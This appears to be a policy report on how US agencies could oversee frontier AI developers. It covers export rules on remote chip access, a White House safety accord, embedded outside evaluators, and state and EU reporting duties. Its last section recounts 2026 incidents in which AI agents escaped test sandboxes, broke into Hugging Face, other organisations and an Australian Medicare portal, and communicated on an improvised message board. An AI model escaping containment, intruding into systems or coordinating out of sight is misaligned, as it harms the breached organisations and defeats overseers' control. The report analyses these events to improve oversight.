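Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained the instruction to collect training reports, but he didn't revoke his own 2021 order on identity checks. Commerce could probably revive the identity checks without a new statute. Extending the reports to American customers would be harder, because the emergency law covers only transactions with a foreign interest.

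### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. It is based on export control law, not the Defense Production Act.

BIS wrote it because, by the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

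The central requirement, section 744.24, works like this:

1. A company wants to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States.
2. It finds out whether the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of computing performance.
3. If it knows that the data centre does, it needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
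4. If the data centre takes on such customers later and passes the threshold, the data centre needs a licence itself, even though the chips haven't moved.

The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

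"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The rule also covers some of the customers' customers. Holland & Knight give the example of a data centre that rents chips to a company outside the listed countries, which then trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS to qualify. WilmerHale point out that systems that generate new content don't qualify, so an online shop could use the exemption for its product rankings but not for its chatbot.

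### Converting the threshold into chips

BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

"Aggregate TPP" is the sum for all the chips in a group:

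12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies access to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold, but the 758th takes it over. BIS didn't convert the threshold into chips. The National Law Review did so from manufacturers' figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
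| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

That is very little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. This is less than 1 percent of the cluster threshold in the 2024 reporting proposal. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take:

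10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

A company with hardware just over the threshold could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days, so it could train a fairly capable smaller model or run an existing one for customers. BIS wanted to restrict both uses, but WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that much hardware a year without a licence.

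A low threshold makes it harder to split an order into small pieces, and BIS also counts "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network, as one. A company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites. Those chips would be of limited use for training one large model but would work well for answering customers' questions.

It is less clear how to count separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, they exceed the threshold only when counted together. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to add them up. The cautious answer is to add them, since BIS refers to access by "companies" in the plural.

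### Making sellers check their customers

The rule leaves most of the investigation to private companies. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and be able to give BIS the details. The checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

If the data centre won't or can't give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. This works well for a small agency because a data centre that ignores its chip supplier's questions may not get its chips, whereas BIS has to pursue a company that ignores a BIS survey, perhaps in court.

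According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that sells chips without a licence must also tell the buyer that anyone who later uses or transfers them to serve restricted companies above the threshold must get one.

BIS had already started to use suppliers and buyers in this way. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) barred exports of certain chips to China unless the recipient screened its own customers and prevented unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory also had to check every shipment before it left the United States.

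Both rules depend on honest answers. A Chinese company that uses a front company in another country may pass a supplier's check, especially if the supplier sees only a summary of the data centre's screening. BIS gets the underlying records only if it asks for them, so it might not discover the deception until long after the company has used the chips.

### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to prohibited users. No licence is needed under this part of the rule if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports to BIS every month.

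These are the most useful reports in the rule for watching American developers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what they must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, so shipments made in December 2026 should appear in a report by 4 January 2027. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed would have left it waiting up to three months for news, but they would have covered developers' plans as well as completed purchases.

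Suppose a report shows that a US cloud provider received 20,000 B200s in Malaysia. Each can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole group does:

20,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second

The chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 64 days. BIS would know from one report where the chips went, how many there were and roughly how soon somebody could train a large model with them. It would not know whether anybody intended to, because the provider might rent the chips to fifty companies, or a developer might use all of them to answer customers' questions.

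### What supplier records reveal about a US developer

Cloud providers hold better evidence than chip sellers. Their records can show when a customer started using a cluster, how many chips it used and for how long. A provider may also be able to guess from patterns of electricity use and network traffic whether the customer is training a model, since a large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks.

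Even the best supplier records can't show what the finished model can do. Two developers could rent the same chips for the same 64 days, and only one might produce a model that can find serious software flaws. The provider also wouldn't normally see safety test results or know which employees had access to an unreleased model. It might notice that a developer was using a great many chips after training had finished, but it couldn't easily tell whether the chips were serving customers or speeding up the developer's own research.

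Neither of Commerce's two schemes covers a US developer that trains a model in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, and the National Law Review notes that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia without needing a licence under that section. The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered that customer if Commerce had finished it.

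| Who uses the computing power, and where | 2024 cloud proposal, if in force | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| US developer, in the United States | No report | No report |
| US developer, in its own data centre in one of the five countries | No report | Monthly report on chips shipped there |
| Chinese company, in the United States | Identity check, and a report on large training runs | No licence or report |
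| Chinese company, in a foreign data centre | Check and report if a US provider supplies the service | Licence above the threshold |

A US developer with its own data centre in Malaysia may therefore appear in BIS's files every time it receives chips there, while a rival with a much larger cluster in Texas doesn't appear at all. BIS would be badly misled if it treated the reports as representative of the industry.

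The gap is due more to policy than to technical difficulty. As long as section 705 remains in force, BIS could ask chip sellers and cloud providers about their largest American customers. A survey of where the country's most powerful AI clusters are and who uses them seems close to an ordinary industrial base survey. BIS could start by asking only about deliveries above a certain size, which would leave out nearly all customers.

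BIS could then compare the suppliers' answers with what developers report. If a developer said it had no large training run planned but its supplier was about to deliver 100,000 chips, an official could ask what the chips were for. The explanation might be innocent, such as a surge in customers. But the developer would find it harder to give a narrow answer if it knew that BIS had the delivery records.

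### Industry's objections on cost and uncertainty

The monthly reports themselves are probably cheap. As an illustration, take 20 exporters that each make 40 reportable shipments a month and spend half an hour on each:

20 × 40 × 12 × 0.5 = 4,800 hours a year

That is slightly less than BIS's estimate for its entire quarterly reporting proposal. The customer checks could take far more time. If a data centre has 400 business customers and needs three hours to trace the ownership of each, the first round will take 1,200 hours. A hundred such data centres would spend 120,000 hours, mostly on customers with no connection to China.

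Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the rule to be onerous. Data centres will need a reliable way to measure the computing power they provide across all their customers. They may have to renegotiate contracts to learn what their customers' customers are doing, and some customers will regard that as none of the data centre's business.

The most urgent problem is the deadline for data centres that were already serving restricted companies. Those providing a "significant volume" of computing power must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS didn't expressly define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12,000,000 threshold. The comment period ends on 19 January, so even if BIS agrees to clarify the term, data centres could have less than a month to act on the clarification.

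BIS has also told companies that some of the deals they made before November were illegal. Since 2023 it has required a licence for exporting advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this requirement always covered exports to a foreign data centre where a restricted company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation.

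Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals significant but contestable. They do seem contestable, because they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. BIS could learn a lot from the disclosures about how Chinese companies have used foreign data centres. But a company that thinks it acted legally has good reason not to confess, and companies may trust BIS's guidance less in future.

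The same history raises doubts about BIS's authority for the new rule. Its authority is strongest for requiring a licence when a company exports the chips, since BIS has long controlled exports according to their end use. It is weaker for treating a later change of customers as a transfer, although BIS's regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in end use. The February deadline is the hardest part to justify, because a data centre that keeps the same chips and customers hasn't exported or transferred anything. WilmerHale note that BIS didn't identify the prohibition from which the licence would exempt such a data centre.

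The rule could also be costly for American companies. It has no exception for foreign data centres run by companies headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud provider must check its customers there as other operators do. If the provider gives up Chinese customers rather than wait for a licence, it loses revenue and BIS loses a source of information about them.

### Whether BIS has the staff to use the information

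With a few hundred employees and many other duties, BIS could easily collect more information than it can use. The licence applications will probably take the most work. Suppose 60 data centres apply before the February deadline and BIS needs 100 hours for each:

60 × 100 = 6,000 hours

An official works about 440 hours in 90 days, so BIS would need around 14 people working on this full time. They would have to understand foreign ownership as well as data centres. If BIS falls behind, much of the harm falls on the applicants, because they can't continue without the licence.

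The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also have trouble answering questions about what the rule means, because its officials must apply vague terms, such as "significant volume", that they may not have chosen. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

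The monthly reports are much easier to handle because most of the answers are numbers and names. The 20 exporters in the earlier example would report 800 shipments a month, and a simple database could add up the chips by owner and location. One analyst could probably look into the unusual entries. This is a better use of a small staff than reading long questionnaires.

Checking that the chips are at the reported location takes more people. Somebody has to visit the data centre, often with the host government's permission, and a visit still won't show who is using the chips remotely. To find that out, BIS would have to ask for the customer records that exporters and data centres now keep. It could pick a few data centres at random each quarter and examine their records closely, which would give the others a reason to keep accurate records.

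## Outside auditors and reports already owed to others

Frontier developers let outsiders examine their safety work, and they owe reports to California, the European Commission and, from January 2027, New York. A small federal agency could save a lot of work by reading these documents, most of which the companies have to produce anyway. But the auditors report to company boards or the public, and other governments ask questions for their own purposes. The agency would need a legal way to get the documents and enough knowledge to decide how far to trust them.

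### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text at length. Each company promised to have:

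1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and that stop them hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

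The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that monitors very little could therefore pass the audit if its monitoring works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Under the accord, the auditor's report also doesn't go to the government.

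The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It may still have some indirect legal force, because a company that advertised its compliance without hiring an auditor would risk an FTC case for deceiving its customers.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord. Trump announced the force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. According to Trump's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), the force reports to him and his chief of staff. It has no statutory powers of its own, though some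 of its members' agencies do.

After the first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said the force had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force also has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

By early December there was still little for anyone to inspect. Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set these dates, as Reuters reported:

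| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, and its board committee may review compliance with standards that are only days old.

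The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The companies might be able to use the antitrust defence in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which also requires a federal official to chair their meetings to develop an agreement. An agency could learn which safeguards the companies find difficult or expensive with a few days of that official's time.

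### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious promise before they signed the accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic started first. By 15 October, six people from METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

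Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

METR has much better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI a few months earlier. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

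Even so, outside readers of the first report from inside Anthropic still have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A federal official isn't a rival, and one who could read the full version could check METR's interpretation.

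OpenAI announced its first phase, with four evaluators, on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
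| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months, two reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

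If the work began when OpenAI announced it, Transluce will finish around 28 December and Apollo around the middle of March.

OpenAI's outside evaluators can see some valuable material, including source code, training data and unreleased models, but they have much less freedom than employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism. For example, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

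Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded, rightly it seems, that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

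In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell points out that large banks are examined by whole teams. Bank examiners also work for the government and can demand documents.

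Six experts at one company are a lot of help to a small agency, though. BIS assigned only three people to its whole microelectronics survey.

### What developers owe to states and to the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must:

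- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

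The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The quarterly summaries are the closest thing in force to the reports BIS proposed in 2024. California can learn from them about models that nobody outside the company has used. But the company decides which assessments to make and how to summarise them, and it can propose a different schedule. It will probably word the summaries carefully, because the official who enforces SB 53 also sues AI companies. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record.

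New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the large American developers have signed a code of practice under the Act that gives them two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm.

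The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and began sending companies information requests that month. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer with revenue of $5 billion a month, the maximum would be:

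$5 billion × 12 × 0.03 = $1.8 billion

In California, the largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the same developer earns in less than nine minutes. Its lawyers will presumably be most careful with its answers to the Commission, so those answers could be the most accurate of all these documents, but also the most guarded.

### Which reports a federal agency could use

One analyst could keep up with the published frameworks and model reports from the handful of frontier developers, but the confidential documents take more effort.

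| Document | Who holds it | How BIS could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to California | The company and the state | From either |
| Quarterly summaries to California | The company and the state | Most easily from the company |
| Incident reports to New York | The company and the state | Most easily from the company |
| Answers to the European Commission | The company and the Commission | Most easily from the company |
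| Accord audits and unredacted evaluations | The company and its auditor | From the company |

SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but that clause apparently doesn't cover the quarterly summaries. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Negotiating one would probably take BIS longer than writing to five companies to ask for copies, much as the FTC did in its 2024 partnership study.

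While section 705 remains in force, BIS could demand copies of any document clearly connected to national defence. A company can send an existing document in minutes, although its lawyers might take longer to decide whether to object. They could argue that section 705 rules out the request because California's emergency office already has adequate data. BIS could reply that it can't see that data, so the data isn't available to it.

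BIS could also accept these filings in place of some of its own questions. Suppose existing filings already answer 60 percent of a 200-hour questionnaire, and attaching them takes ten hours:

200 × 0.4 + 10 = 90 hours

If BIS accepted reports that developers already owe to others, nine developers answering every quarter would save 9 × 4 × 110 = 3,960 hours a year. BIS would have to check that the other report answers its question. For example, a report of critical safety incidents in California might leave out a model that broke into another company's network and did little damage, because most of the incidents the state defines that way involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

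A federal report can also substitute for a state one. SB 53 lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and companies that follow the designated rule don't have to report separately to the state. Federal officials could spare companies a duplicate report by writing a strict enough rule, without overriding state law.

The administration has instead tried to get rid of state AI laws. Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025 to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and MeriTalk reports that Republican lawmakers have since pushed for a single national approach. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing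 their reporting duties, federal officials would lose the filings too.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would fill some of that gap. According to Crowell & Moring, it includes independent third-party evaluation and internal risk management. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the bill. European duties would still apply whatever Congress did about state laws.

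If BIS routinely demanded everything METR had seen, Anthropic might start showing METR less. Congress dealt with a similar problem in banking by letting banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else, but AI companies have no such protection. BIS could reduce this risk by asking only for redacted evidence that the evaluator says affected its conclusions. METR already lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

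### What pollution audits in India show

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 factories, published in 2013.

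About half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules. The regulator randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

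AI evaluators have reputations to protect, and some depend less on their clients than the Gujarat auditors did. METR has made a practice of not charging AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. OpenAI offers assessors money or computing credits, as described in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back. Commercial auditors competing for the accord's signatories as clients will have a reason to be easy to work with.

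A common fund and random assignment would help here too. Federal agencies generally have to hand money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress says otherwise, so a private body would have to hold the fund. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that may be able to do this. Rubio-Licht compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without a government supervisor would let the companies choose who checks them.

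The lack of standards is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, so a second technician could show that the first one was wrong. An AI auditor who calls a company's monitoring "adequate" is giving an opinion, and another expert may disagree in good faith. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

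Developers currently help write the standards by which others will judge them. In May, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform emerging standards. Auditors also lack standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors, a question in which she has an interest because her company sells such audits. California has begun to address this with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

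An agency that relies on other people's checks can also lose the skill to judge them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of its certification work on the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight software more power to push the plane's nose down, and the agency's own experts didn't fully understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

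Repeating part of each audit, as the technicians did in Gujarat, would help an agency keep its skills and catch mistakes. Suppose an auditor's report contains 40 factual claims that officials can test, of which four are false. If they recheck eight at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 61 percent

If each check takes two officials a week, covering all six signatories once a year would need:

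8 checks × 80 hours × 6 companies = 3,840 hours

That is a little over two full-time posts. The posts would have to go to people who can run the tests themselves, and CAISI has some of the few people in government who can.

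## What each tool would have revealed about the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. The companies have published many of the dates, and an Australian inquiry has revealed others. These dates give a rough idea of how soon a US agency could have learned of each incident using each tool, such as a survey or an interview.

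### When each incident happened and who knew

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability when they escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its agents on 19 July, connected them to the breach the next day and told the public on 21 July.

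The US government may have heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which draws on Reuters. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained several inaccuracies but didn't list them. The White House knew of OpenAI's role by 23 July, when Rozen reported for Reuters that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed.

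Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw agent activity on an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI took the system offline. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

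Anthropic's breaches began in April. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its Claude models they had no internet access during hacking exercises. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic used, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, starting on 23 July. It had found all three breaches by the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Anthropic doesn't mention telling a government.

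On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Documents tabled in parliament (summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

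| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | White House by 23 July | 21 July |
| Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | No date published | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

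OpenAI's agents also attacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Any answer about what an agency would have learned is a guess. The cases are few and come from two companies, which supplied most of the dates. This section can't include incidents that nobody has found, and those may be the ones that every tool would miss.

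Hindsight also makes it easy to write the right question. When the FTC sent its chatbot orders in September 2025, few officials would have thought to ask whether agents were leaving each other messages. It is therefore fairer to ask first whether a tool, as its supporters proposed it, would have covered the incident. The earliest date the tool could have revealed the incident is then its best case, which assumes a perfect question and an honest company.

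### Yearly and quarterly questions

If BIS had surveyed every developer each January and received the answers in March, the March 2026 answers would have arrived before the first known breach, and the next set would come in March 2027. A survey sent in August would have revealed much more, but only because the timing happened to be lucky.

The quarterly rule proposed in 2024 would have done better than a January survey, though still not well. OpenAI's notice of planned activities would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and five days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. If BIS had sent questions on 15 July, the answers would have been due on 14 August. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the public what had happened.

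OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if it had been very diligent, it could have included the breach in the answers due on 14 August. Otherwise, the next answers would have been due on 14 November, about two months after OpenAI voluntarily told Australia.

This was partly bad luck, but quarterly reporting is also slow. If BIS always sent its questions on the filing date, answers would fall due about every 91 days. A company that noticed an incident on a random day would wait, on average, about six and a half weeks until its next answers were due. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia, which Albanese considered far too long.

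BIS also probably would not have asked the right question. The rule's topics were broad enough to include models' behavior during tests, but the concerns BIS listed in 2024 were mostly about models' capabilities. A developer could have answered a question about hacking ability with a test score, without mentioning that the model had left the test environment.

### Notice within five days

A five-day notice would have been much faster if it had covered this kind of event. Palisade's trigger, a major gain in capability, might not have covered an accident. MIRI's trigger, a significant unanticipated development, fits better.

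The result for Hugging Face depends on which discovery starts the clock:

| What OpenAI had found | Date found | Notice due five days later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 31 May |
| Suspicious activity, traced to a hacking test | 27 June | 2 July |
| Agents in control of an internal system | 5 July | 10 July |
| A link to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 25 July |

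The last notice would have arrived four days after the public announcement. The one before it would have arrived on a Friday, and the attack started the next day. An agency would have needed extraordinary luck to read it, understand it and call OpenAI in time. A notice on 2 July would have left nine days before the attack, and one on 31 May about six weeks.

OpenAI might reasonably have thought that none of the first three discoveries needed reporting. At that stage it knew of no damage to anyone else, and its on-call staff in June didn't think the activity justified stopping a test. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware in early July of the message board or its significance. A legal duty to report might have helped even if no official had read the notice, because someone senior would probably have had to approve it and could have asked why the test was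 still running.

The five-day notice would have been most useful for the Medicare breach. OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August, 24 days before the company contacted Australia. But the notice would have gone to BIS in Washington, so Australia would have learned of the breach earlier only if BIS had passed the notice on quickly.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. A five-day notice requirement would also have to allow partial information. Otherwise a company could delay its notice for several more weeks while it checked its facts.

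OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reports compulsory and create a new regulator (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

Someone also has to read the notices. OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia didn't look at it for almost 36 hours. The agency didn't confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. BIS could easily lose as much time if nobody on duty understood a notice.

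### Interviews with staff

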